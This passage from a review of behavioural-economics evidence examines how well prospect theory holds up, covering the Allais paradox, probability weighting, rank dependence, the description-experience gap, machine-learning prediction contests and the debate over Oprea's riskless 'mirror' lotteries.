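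Allais's second example led to the common ratio effect, of which the certainty effect is the best-known case. In 1979, 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but only 35% preferred a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility theory, the first majority preference implies that u(3,000)/u(4,000) is above 0.8, and the second implies that it is below 0.8. With the 1992 probability weights, any ratio between 0.61 and 0.90 produces both preferences, and the 1992 value function gives a ratio of 0.78.

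### How often the patterns appear

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalyses experiments from 29 studies, and *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reanalyses experiments from 39 articles. The three economists recovered each person's pair of choices and compared how many people showed the expected pattern with how many showed its reverse, which also violates expected utility theory.

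| | Designs | Pairs of choices | Expected pattern | No systematic violation | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais paradox | 81 | 8,947 | 38 (47%) | 27 (33%) | 16 (20%) |
| Common ratio effect | 143 | 14,909 | 85 (59%) | 43 (30%) | 15 (10%) |

The reviews call the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It is more common with large hypothetical prizes, but experimenters can't pay out millions, so it is hard to tell from the reviews whether the size of the prize matters or the fact that it isn't real. An experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, which used a representative Dutch sample, helps to separate the two. The size of the prize mattered a good deal, while real payment made little difference. When the top prize was a hypothetical sum worth about $5.7 million, 34% showed the Allais pattern and 16% its reverse. When the top prize was worth about $28, the figures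 were 15% and 6% for hypothetical money and 19% and 7% for real money.

Larger real prizes made the Allais pattern more common in one review but the common ratio pattern less common in the other. The common ratio estimate, however, is not significant once Blavatskyy and colleagues allow for similarities between experiments in the same country.

How the gambles are described also affects the results. In 1989, John Conlisk gave 236 people Allais's example in its usual form, and 44% showed the Allais pattern while 7% showed its reverse. When he gave another 212 people the same gambles broken into three steps, 11% showed the Allais pattern and 17% showed its reverse. In the common ratio experiments, the pattern was about 21 percentage points more likely when the gambles were described as simple lists of probabilities than when they were described as several stages.

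Both patterns are also more common when the two prizes are close in size. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that similar prizes make the choice harder. But prospect theory also predicts this effect, because a person with the 1992 weights shows the Allais pattern only if the prizes are fairly close in value. This kind of fragility therefore doesn't count against the theory.

How the probabilities are divided between the prizes is more of a problem for the standard formula. In Allais's example, the riskier option moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to nothing. When experimenters split the points evenly, the reverse pattern tends to be more common. In Chris Starmer's 1992 experiment, the riskier option had a 10% chance of the top prize and a 10% chance of nothing. Of his 124 students, who played for real money, 9% showed the Allais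 pattern and 27% its reverse. In 2013, Pavlo Blavatskyy found a larger imbalance, with 4% showing the Allais pattern and 44% its reverse. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the standard formula predicts that a typical person will show the Allais pattern in Starmer's problem, so it gets the direction wrong.

The common ratio effect depends most on how far the experimenter scales down the probabilities. Lowering the ratio from its median of 0.25 to Allais's original 0.01 makes the effect about 13 percentage points more likely. Prospect theory predicts this, but so does a theory in which people simply make mistakes.

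### How noise can imitate the effect

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that this could produce a common ratio effect by itself. Suppose a person follows expected utility theory but makes errors, which are more likely when the options are close in value. Dividing both probabilities by four for the second choice also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so errors become more likely. If the person takes the safe option 80% of the time in the first choice, they would take it 59% of the time in the second under a logistic choice model (a common S-shaped link between differences in value and choice rates). A researcher would see a gap of 21 percentage points even though the person's values and weights are consistent with expected utility theory.

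Errors of this kind move one person's choice rate towards 50% but never past it. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which counts a common ratio effect only if the majority choice switches from one option to the other. By this test, 41% of the 143 designs show the effect and 7% show its reverse.

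That is good evidence against noise as a complete explanation, but the stricter test can fail when people differ. Suppose that 60% of people mildly prefer the safe option and take it 85% of the time, while the rest almost always gamble (99.99% of the time). Overall, 51% of choices are safe. When the probabilities are divided by four, the logistic model predicts that the first group will choose the safe option 61% of the time and the second group 9%, so the total falls to 40% and most choices are now gambles. However, no mixture of people who choose this way could take the total from 80% to much below 56%, and in Kahneman and Tversky's data it fell to 35%.

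A looser model of noise can explain even that result if errors affect the two choices differently. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, conclude that researchers can infer little from the existing choice data without strong assumptions about noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a model this loose can hardly ever be proved wrong. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which people followed prospect theory with some random error, and noisy expected utility theory could explain all but three. Their majority test correctly rejected the theory in 9,727.

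They also question whether the noise belongs in the valuation of each gamble. If a person's taste for risk varies from moment to moment, but the person always follows expected utility theory, then with any given taste they would prefer the safe option in both choices or in neither. The choice rates should then be equal, and any gap would be evidence against the theory. Whether a gap counts as evidence against the theory therefore depends on what makes people inconsistent, which we can't determine from the choice rates alone.

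### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations. Using the earlier probabilities, a participant might answer two questions:

What sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $30?

What amount, with a 25% chance of receiving it, is as good as a 20% chance of $30?

Under expected utility theory the two answers should be the same, because dividing both probabilities by four leaves their ratio unchanged. The 1992 parameters predict about $17 for the first and $26.50 for the second. Errors make individual answers less precise, but symmetrical errors should not make the second answer systematically higher.

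In an online experiment with 900 people, McGranaghan and colleagues found that valuations did not differ systematically in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Individuals' valuations varied considerably, and people whose valuations showed a common ratio pattern were also more likely to show one in their choices. This suggests that the valuations measured real differences between people, and that the preference behind the common ratio effect exists in some people but is not typical.

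Echenique and Tserenjigmid have two objections. The first is that valuation tests need strong assumptions of their own. Averages can mislead unless people are neutral towards risk, and counting how many people give a higher second answer works only if the errors in the two answers are suitably symmetrical. They prove that, with the right errors, someone who follows expected utility theory could produce any pair of average valuations. The proof shows only how the test could fail. To hide a gap as large as the one between $17 and $26.50, the errors would have to distort the two answers by different amounts that happened to offset it.

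The second objection concerns the choice of gambles. Earlier experimenters mostly used sure amounts between 75% and 100% of the gamble's expected value, where a reversal is most likely, while McGranaghan and colleagues covered a wider range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated the choices of a person who follows prospect theory exactly for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and only 383 (10.5%) produced the common ratio pattern. In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice tasks, the majority test showed the effect 10% of the time, close to that prediction, but it showed the reverse equally often, which prospect theory does not predict.

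Valuations and choices may also differ because people think about them differently. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* found that the most common choices showed Allais's pattern, while the most common happiness ratings were consistently risk averse. If people do think about the tasks differently, neither method is just a more accurate version of the other. A common ratio effect in choices may reflect how people really choose, but not how they value gambles.

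### Does an outcome's rank affect its weight?

Rank dependence, the feature added in 1992, means that an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the other outcomes. In a lottery with a 40% chance of $30, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18, the $24 is the middle prize, so its weight is w(0.7) − w(0.4), or 0.16. If the $30 prize drops to $20, the $24 becomes the best prize and its weight nearly doubles to w(0.3), or 0.32, although its probability is still 30%. The $18 is the worst prize in both cases, so its weight stays at 0.47.

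Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested this by measuring how people trade one prize against another. Suppose the $24 prize in the example goes up by $5, and the $18 prize is reduced by just enough to make the lottery exactly as good as before. If value is roughly proportional to money over such small amounts, the 1992 weights imply a reduction of about $1.80 when the third prize is $30 and about $3.40 when it is $20. If rank doesn't matter, the two reductions should be the same.

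The weights were almost the same. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019), an earlier version of the article, estimated changes in relative weights of between −3% and +3%, while the usual parameters imply changes about ten times as large. Rank would hardly matter if people weighted probabilities almost linearly, but Bernheim and Sprenger ruled this out by varying the probabilities themselves, which affected the weights in a clearly non-linear way.

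The 1979 version of prospect theory implies that splitting a prize into several slightly different ones makes a lottery much more attractive. Bernheim and Sprenger found no such pattern, so their result does not support that version. They suggest that people dislike complexity and value a lottery less when it has more outcomes.

In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) reply that the participants used mental shortcuts instead of expressing their preferences. An obvious shortcut in the example is to ignore the third prize, which stays the same within each question, and balance the other two. Anyone who does this will give the same answer whatever the third prize is. Abdellaoui and colleagues add that earlier tests that prevented such shortcuts supported rank dependence. Peter Wakker, a co-author, also argues that the main experiment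 tested rank dependence where researchers already knew it to be weak. He further argues that a dislike of complexity cannot prevent the absurd choices that the 1979 weights allow.

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, changed the procedure to address five concerns and still found that rank made no difference. Wakker then published *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (2023), Bernheim and Sprenger replied, and Wakker responded in 2024, accusing them of fallacies and miscitations.

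The objection about shortcuts is plausible, but it may also apply to the 1992 parameters. Tversky and Kahneman obtained those by having people compare a gamble with a list of sure amounts. If people use shortcuts when they adjust one prize to offset another, they may also use them when they make that comparison. It would then be hard to tell which answers reflect the true weights.

### A choice the 1992 theory rules out

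The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has devised several paradoxes that count against the 1992 theory whatever its parameters. One of them uses these gambles:

Gamble G: 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12

Gamble H: 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12

G is better than H because it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and for some amounts it is more likely. Decision theorists say that G stochastically dominates H. G gives a 90% chance of at least $96, compared with 85% for H, and a 95% chance of at least $14, compared with 90% for H. The chance of at least $90 is 90% for both, and both always pay at least $12.

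Birnbaum's 1997 method for constructing such pairs starts with a gamble that offers a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. He makes G by splitting the $12 outcome in two and raising one part to $14, and H by splitting the $96 outcome in two and lowering one part to $90. This makes G better than the original gamble and H worse, but G has one attractive outcome and two poor ones, while H has two attractive outcomes and one poor one.

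Under the 1992 theory, the value of G minus the value of H is:

[w(0.90) − w(0.85)] · [v(96) − v(90)] + [w(0.95) − w(0.90)] · [v(14) − v(12)]

All four brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money and gives more weight to higher probabilities, so G has the higher value however curved the value function or the weights. But Birnbaum's *A Comparison of Five Models that Predict Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance* (2005), which covers seven studies with 1,802 participants, found that most participants chose the worse gamble in problems of this kind. The proportion who did so varied systematically with the probabilities, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

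Weighting each probability separately, as in the 1979 theory, predicts this choice correctly. If the 1992 formula is applied to each probability on its own, G is worth 42.0 and H 44.9, because the 5% chance of $90 receives a weight of 0.13. Rank dependence prevents the theory from predicting that people will choose dominated gambles, but in this case they do. The aversion to complexity that Bernheim and Sprenger propose doesn't explain the choice either, since both gambles have three outcomes.

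The way the gambles are presented seems to be responsible. When both gambles list the 85% and 5% parts separately, people can easily see that G is at least as good on every line, and they tend to choose it. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this weakness in 1992, and Birnbaum's result shows that such cases are easy to construct.

### What can be said about the weights

The best-supported part of the account is that people do not weight probabilities linearly. They often care more about removing the last small risk of getting nothing than about an equal change in probability elsewhere, particularly when the prizes are similar and the gambles are simple lists. Ruggeri and colleagues found this certainty effect in all 19 countries they studied, and even Bernheim and Sprenger, who reject the 1992 version of prospect theory, found clearly non-linear weights.

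It is less certain that distorted probabilities explain the Allais paradox. Jack Stecher and his co-authors (2020) attribute it to a dislike of receiving nothing, and found little or no evidence for the certainty effect in their experiments. Their explanation resembles fuzzy-trace theory's contrast between some money and none. In most classic problems, removing the risk also removes the chance of getting nothing, so those problems can't be used to distinguish between the explanations.

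The evidence that a single weighting function applies to every gamble is weak. The standard formula fails when the riskier option splits its probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes, and it greatly overstates the difference between the paired valuations. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) mapped both of Allais's patterns over a wide range of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that no leading theory explains.

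Rank dependence has the weakest direct support. There is a good mathematical reason to include it, but whether experiments detect it depends on how researchers ask the question, as does the exact shape of the weighting curve they find. The economists Shubatt and Yang note that valuation tasks have been central to developing and testing theories of risky choice, including the 1992 version of prospect theory. A curve estimated from valuations is reasonable for predicting other valuations, but weights estimated from choices between similar gambles are better for predicting choices.

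## Choices learned from experience and large choice datasets

In almost all the experiments so far, people read the exact payoffs and probabilities before choosing. Outside the laboratory, they more often learn the odds by trying things and seeing what happens. People who learn this way tend to choose as if rare events mattered less than their probability warrants, which is the opposite of what prospect theory's weights imply. Researchers call this difference between choices from stated odds and choices from experience the description-experience gap. When the odds are stated, prospect theory predicts choices fairly well, but in large datasets, models that compare the two options directly predict them better.

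### A rare prize that most people never saw

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) divided 100 students at the Technion in Haifa into two groups. One group read descriptions of the gambles. The other saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked. Each press showed one randomly drawn outcome. When they felt ready, they chose one button to draw from for real money, at 2 cents a point.

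In one problem, students chose between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points, which has an expected value of 3.2 points. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory gives the gamble a value of 3.93 and the sure 3 points a value of 2.63, so it predicts that a typical person would gamble. Among students who read a description of the options, 48% gambled, compared with only 20% of those who learned about the options by sampling outcomes.

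The median student in the sampling group tried the gamble seven times. The probability of seven draws without a 32 is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so we might expect about 12 of the 25 students facing this problem never to see it. In fact, 18 never did. These students had only seen the gamble give 0 points, so taking the sure 3 points was sensible. Of the six students who saw the 32 at least as often as its probability implied, four chose the gamble.

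Small samples underrepresent rare events more often than they overrepresent them. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of some event. On average, each person should see the event twice, but 392 people will see it once or never, and 323 will see it three times or more.

The table shows the four problems with a sure alternative.

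| Gamble | Sure alternative | Chose gamble after reading | Chose gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The students who read the descriptions roughly followed the fourfold pattern, although they split evenly on the unlikely gain. Those who sampled showed the reverse pattern in every row.

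### What remains after sampling error

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found the gap again, but it was smaller than the 2004 average of 36 percentage points. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports the meta-analysis's averages as 18.7 points for choices between a risky and a safe option and 7 points for choices between two risky ones.

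Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. That part of the gap isn't evidence of how people weight probabilities, since people can't underweight a prize they have never seen. Prospect theory might well predict these choices correctly if a researcher entered the frequencies each person saw instead of the true probabilities. But the theory doesn't predict how long people will sample, so it can't predict their choices from the true probabilities alone.

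The gap persisted when sampling error was close to zero, and the causes of the remaining gap are less clear. One possible cause is that people give more weight to recent draws. In the 2004 experiment, the average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. However, Wulff and colleagues found this effect only when people could decide when to stop drawing, so it may partly reflect people stopping just after an outcome that made up their minds. They also found signs that people weight learned and stated probabilities differently, but only in choices between a risky and a safe option.

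The gap between choices from description and choices from experience may not require rare outcomes, since *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports a gap even when both outcomes of the gamble are equally likely. Some of the gap may come from what people know rather than how they learned it. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that a description states the true probabilities, while a sample shows only frequencies, which leave some doubt about which option is better.

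### Learned values in 11 countries

*Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2024) found a large gap even though participants had ample opportunity to see every possible outcome. The study tested 561 people, about 50 in each country. Participants first learned about eight symbols, which always appeared in the same four pairs. They made 120 choices, about 30 per pair, and after each one they saw the outcomes of both symbols.

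The researchers then rearranged the pairs and stopped showing participants the results of their choices. In one new pair, one symbol had a 25% chance of 10 points and the other a 75% chance of 1 point. The first is worth 2.5 points on average and the second 0.75, yet participants chose the first only 33% of the time. When the same people later saw the two options described in numbers, they chose the first about 60% of the time.

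Anlló and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the options were originally paired. The 25% chance of 10 points had appeared beside a 75% chance of 10 points, so people had learned to avoid it. The 75% chance of 1 point had been the better symbol in its pair. People seem to have remembered how each symbol compared with its neighbour instead of how many points it gave. Risk aversion doesn't explain the reversal, because the same people preferred the 10-point option when they could read the odds.

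Participants made this mistake at similar rates in all 11 countries, but their choices between described lotteries differed significantly from country to country. Anlló and colleagues conclude that learning from rewards is more stable across cultures than choosing from descriptions. The evidence for stability is decent but limited, because most participants were students or graduates in their twenties, and 50 people per country is too few to rule out modest differences.

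### A prediction contest

Experiments like these show where a theory fails, but not how well it predicts choices in general. A 2018 contest called CPC18 compared theories on that basis by giving teams data on 210 choice problems and asking them to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. In some problems, people got feedback after each choice or weren't told the probabilities.

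*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) scored the 20 entries by their "equivalent number of observations". A model with a score of 10 predicts the next person's behaviour as well as the average behaviour of 10 other people would. The winner, a machine-learning model, scored 23.7. Its inputs included the predictions of BEAST, a psychological model, and 13 features based on the mechanisms BEAST assumes. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th.

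BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools") is a model in which people respond mainly to expected value and to how likely each option is to leave them with regret. Unlike prospect theory, it has no value function or decision weights. It grew out of research on learning from feedback, but Plonsky and colleagues compared it with prospect theory on described gambles without feedback, where it should have had no advantage.

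| Model | Score by itself | Score as an input to machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory (1992), with random error | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Prospect theory (1992), without random error | 1.0 | 6.1 |

The bottom row shows that the theory's accuracy depends heavily on the choice model. Without random error, the theory predicts the next person's behaviour no better than watching one other person would. BEAST's lead over the middle row is large, but the comparison favours it somewhat, because several of the organisers had developed BEAST and they fitted it to additional choices that the other models did not use. The test also covered only 48 problems.

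### Ten thousand gambles

Members of the winning team then collected a far larger dataset, choices13k. It contains 13,006 computer-generated problems, answered by 14,711 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports an average of 16 people per problem.

*SimBench* (2025) reproduces a question about two machines. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 with a 5% chance. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 with a 5% chance. Machine A is worth $3.55 more on average, but prospect theory with its 1992 parameters predicts a slight preference for B, because it gives a lot of weight to the 5% chance of not winning the $26.

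In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 of the problems to compare classes of theory. A neural network can learn almost any relationship between inputs and outputs, so they restricted each network to the form of one theory. For expected utility theory, the network could learn any utility curve but had to use the true probabilities. For prospect theory, it could also learn any probability weighting curve. The researchers then removed the restrictions one at a time, until the last network could use all the information about both gambles in any way. They trained each network on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others.

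| Model | What it can learn | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | any utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory (1979 form) | any utility and weighting curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | which of two utility and two weighting curves suit each problem | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | any relationship between the two gambles and the choice | 84.8% |

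Probability weighting improved expected utility theory by less than one percentage point, and the learned weighting curve exaggerated small probabilities much less than the usual estimates do. The 1992 version of prospect theory did better than the 1979 version when the networks had little data but slightly worse when they had a lot. Unlike the 1979 version, the 1992 version can't explain the dominated choices that Birnbaum found. None of 21 other published theories beat prospect theory.

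Even a perfect theory would score below 100%, because it would make many apparent errors. If 55% of the population prefers one option, the majority in a sample of 16 people will favour the other about a quarter of the time.

The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other, which neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory allows. The payoffs of the other gamble mattered most. Peterson and colleagues found that prospect theory did relatively badly when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and when the choice was between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble. In the first case, almost everybody will take $21 over $20, but a model that turns a small difference in value into a small difference in choice rates will predict something close to an even split.

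The mixture of theories deals with this by giving dominated gambles a fixed, learned chance of being chosen. For all other problems, it blends two utility curves, one with loss aversion and one without, and two weighting curves, one that exaggerates small probabilities and one that doesn't. The blend depends on features of both gambles, such as their largest and smallest payoffs. Loss aversion and probability weighting therefore improve predictions for only some problems, much as the experiments on lambda and the Allais paradox suggest.

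The best networks predicted better than BEAST once they had enough data, but BEAST remained useful as part of hybrid models. A March 2025 version of the article on CPC18 reports that the winning type of hybrid, now called BEAST-GB, predicted risky choices more accurately than neural networks and established behavioural models. The final article, published in November 2025, concludes that behavioural theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory predicts poorly by itself.

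*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) points the same way as Peterson and colleagues' results. It describes a computer search for short formulas that fit choices13k. The search found both expected utility theory and prospect theory without being given either, and its version of prospect theory predicted 82.4% of majority choices, almost exactly the neural network's figure. Two very different methods both stopped at about 82%, which suggests that better value and weighting curves will not improve prospect theory much. The best formula the search found kept prospect theory's curved values and weights but changed how the two gambles are compared.

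### Averages, individuals and explanations

All these scores are for group averages. If a group splits evenly between two options, everyone may be undecided, or each half may firmly prefer a different option. In both cases, a model can predict the 50% perfectly without helping to predict what a particular person will choose.

When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture of theories to individual participants, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. These are typical errors of about 24 and 25 percentage points, so the more complicated model predicts individuals only slightly better. *OptScientist* (2026) uses an automated search to find formulas for the CPC18 data and scores their predictions separately for 686 participants. The formulas can use what a person earned, and could have earned, in earlier rounds, which a theory of one-off described gambles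 leaves out.

A model can predict choices well without explaining them. The unrestricted network predicts best but, as Peterson and colleagues acknowledge, offers limited psychological insight. The mixture of theories is easier to interpret, but its success doesn't prove that people switch between two utility curves, because the formula found in 2026 also fits well and uses a different mechanism. A more promising use of an opaque model is to find new experiments. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) trains a small network on choices13k, then searches its predictions for sets of choices that no utility function could produce. Researchers can then test those choice problems on people, as Allais did with his.

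Explanations written by a language model are weaker evidence. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), a model learned to reason in words before predicting choices from choices13k. A second language model labelled the psychological ideas in that reasoning, and "prospect theory" came up 113 times, compared with 19 for "expected utility theory". Both models were presumably trained on a lot of text about prospect theory, so the count may reflect that text more than how the participants made their choices.

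### What the datasets leave out

The payments in choices13k were small, and nobody could lose money. Participants received 10% of one outcome as a bonus, so the $26 prize was worth $2.60, and a negative outcome meant no bonus. If both machines offered only losses, the choice had no effect on pay. The loss aversion that Peterson and colleagues' model learned therefore describes how people respond to losses shown on a screen, which may differ from how they respond to losing their own money.

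The sample is also limited to people in one country who do online tasks for pay. Because a computer generated the problems at random, many probably have an obviously better option that most theories predict people will choose. A random set of problems gives a fair picture of the theories' average accuracy, but it makes the theories look more alike than they do on problems designed to tell them apart.

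Finally, nearly all the gambles are abstract pairs of payoffs and probabilities in a fixed format, so the dataset can't test whether framing a gamble differently would change the choice. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) begins to address this with a dataset of 1,000 choices between lotteries described in ordinary language, without exact payoffs or probabilities. Participants have to judge for themselves how likely and how large the outcomes are, whereas the formulas of prospect theory take both as given.

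## Are the patterns preferences or mistakes?

The experiments show what people choose, but not whether those choices serve them well. Suppose someone pays $3.70 for a 10% chance of $25, as the 1992 parameters predict. An adviser has no reason to interfere if this person understands the odds and enjoys long shots. But if the person has misjudged what the ticket is worth, the adviser could help by pointing out that it returns $2.50 on average. The purchase looks the same in both cases, so telling a preference from a mistake requires other evidence. Governments that regulate insurance or gambling need that evidence, as does anyone who tries to infer what people want from what they choose.

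Since 2024, much of the debate has been about an experiment that kept the format of a gamble but took away the risk.

### Gambles without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes of money. In one set, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 held nothing. When the set was a lottery, the participant would receive the contents of one box, opened at random, and so had a 10% chance of $25. When the same set was what Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant would receive the total in all 100 boxes divided by 100, which was $250 ÷ 100 = $2.50 for certain.

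People who like or dislike risk can reasonably value the lottery at more or less than $2.50. But the mirror is only a roundabout description of $2.50, so valuing it at anything else is a mistake that costs money.

In the main version, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. A randomly chosen half started with the lotteries and the rest with the mirrors. Ten of the 12 sets offered a gain or a loss of $25 with a probability between 10% and 90%. For each one, participants went down a list of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps and marked where they would start to prefer the money to the boxes. The other two sets measured loss aversion. Half the boxes contained a loss of $10 or $15, and participants said how large the gain in the other half had to be for them to accept the set.

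People valued lotteries and mirrors almost identically. They overvalued the mirrors of unlikely gains, undervalued the mirrors of likely ones, and made the matching errors for losses. The fourfold pattern therefore appeared without any risk, and it was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong, although the mirrors people turned down could not lose them money. For example, a mirror with $16 in half the boxes and −$10 in the other half pays $3 for certain, so someone who refuses it gives up $3.

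People who showed the pattern in one task tended to show it in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 82% of participants as showing the pattern for mirrors, and only 14% as showing it for lotteries alone. He concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from complexity, meaning the effort of working out the value of something with many parts. On this view, policymakers should not treat the patterns as people's real wishes.

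Oprea suggests that people make a rough guess to avoid the effort of setting up the problem. Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. The fourfold pattern was somewhat weaker for both lotteries and mirrors in a different sample, made up of 113 students who played for five times as much money. For mirrors in this sample, the pattern was 82% as strong as for lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

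### Confusion and random answers

In 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and argued that many of his participants had not understood the task. Simonsohn summarised their case on Data Colada. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a simple lottery before they valued the lotteries, and four about its mirror before they valued the mirrors. Each question had three answers to choose from, and 75% of participants got at least one question wrong. Among the 25% who answered every question correctly, the median participant valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

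Many valuations were also incoherent. About 21% of Oprea's participants valued a smaller chance of a prize above a larger chance of the same prize, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. This error is much more basic than those in Birnbaum's specially constructed gambles, where most people choose the worse option because it is hard to see that it is worse. Even among participants who had answered every question correctly, 12.4% gave incoherent valuations, more than in any of the earlier studies that Banki and colleagues examined.

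Confusion could produce the fourfold pattern in two ways. People who mistake a mirror for a lottery will value it as they would a lottery. People who answer at random will also appear to follow prospect theory. Random answers between $0 and $25 average $12.50, which is far above the $2.50 expected value of a 10% chance of $25 and far below the $22.50 expected value of a 90% chance. For losses, random answers average −$12.50, which makes an unlikely loss look worse than it is and a likely loss look better.

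It doesn't take many careless people to produce a noticeable effect. Suppose that seven people in eight value the 10% chance at exactly $2.50 and the eighth answers at random. The average valuation is then:

(7/8 × $2.50) + (1/8 × $12.50) = $3.75

The 1992 formula predicts almost exactly this for a person who overweights small probabilities. But the same mixture gives an average of $21.25 for the 90% chance, while the formula predicts about $17. More than half of the participants would have to answer at random to bring the average that low, so random answers alone don't explain the 1992 results well. Those results were also medians, and in this example the median stays at $2.50.

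When people choose between two options, random answers instead push the split towards 50:50, which makes prospect theory's patterns harder to detect. Careless answering therefore can't explain why majorities reverse in the disease problem, or in the 1981 choices between gains and losses of money. It mainly casts doubt on evidence from valuations, including the data behind the 1992 parameters.

Wu used this property in a follow-up experiment with choices between two options. Data Colada reports that people gambled more often on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Only about half took the 10% lottery, so this supports a difference between likely and unlikely gains but not a general taste for long shots. But when Ferdinand Vieider ran a similar comparison, people's choices between mirrors were nearly identical to their choices between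 lotteries, according to Oprea.

### Does the result hold at the mean?

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that his critics dropped three quarters of the participants and also switched from the mean to the median. If only the first change is made, leaving the people who answered every question correctly, the mean valuations of mirrors still show the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, and they differ significantly from expected value in every task. Oprea argues that the median represents these data badly because it falls where many people give the correct value. Over most of the distribution, valuations of mirrors and lotteries look alike. When people depart from expected value, about three quarters of their errors are in the direction that prospect theory predicts, for mirrors as well as lotteries.

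That last figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. For a mirror worth $2.50 on a scale from $0 to $25, 90% of the possible answers are too high. If people answered the eight fourfold tasks at random, over 80% of their errors would be in the predicted direction. Also, if most people value a mirror correctly and a minority guess, the median will be correct but the mean will show the fourfold pattern. Both sides may therefore be right about the numbers. Most participants who passed the quiz understood mirrors, and the errors of the rest resembled what prospect theory predicts.

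Oprea also argues that the quiz was meant to teach people, not test them. Participants received feedback, could try again as often as they liked, and had no incentive to be right the first time. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Fewer than half of the errors were the kind people would make by mistaking a mirror for a lottery, and only 10% of participants made that kind of error on all three questions that could reveal it. Oprea thinks quiz errors are mainly a sign of low effort. He supports this by showing that people who made more errors departed further from expected value for lotteries as well as mirrors. If they had confused mirrors with lotteries, only their valuations of mirrors should have been affected.

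Part of the disagreement is over words. Banki and colleagues call careless answers measurement error, while Oprea counts them among the shortcuts he designed mirrors to detect. The factual part is how much of the evidence from ordinary lotteries comes from careless answers. Oprea relies on the correlation between people's errors on mirrors and their errors on lotteries, which stayed above 0.5 among people with a perfect quiz score. But people who are careless about mirrors will probably be careless about lotteries too, so the correlation doesn't show that careful people make the same mistakes. One experiment with many incoherent answers also can't show how common carelessness was in earlier studies that had few. Banki and colleagues have the better argument here, although Oprea notes that Vieider found similar results for mirrors and lotteries in a study with few incoherent answers.

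### What a shared pattern would mean for prospect theory

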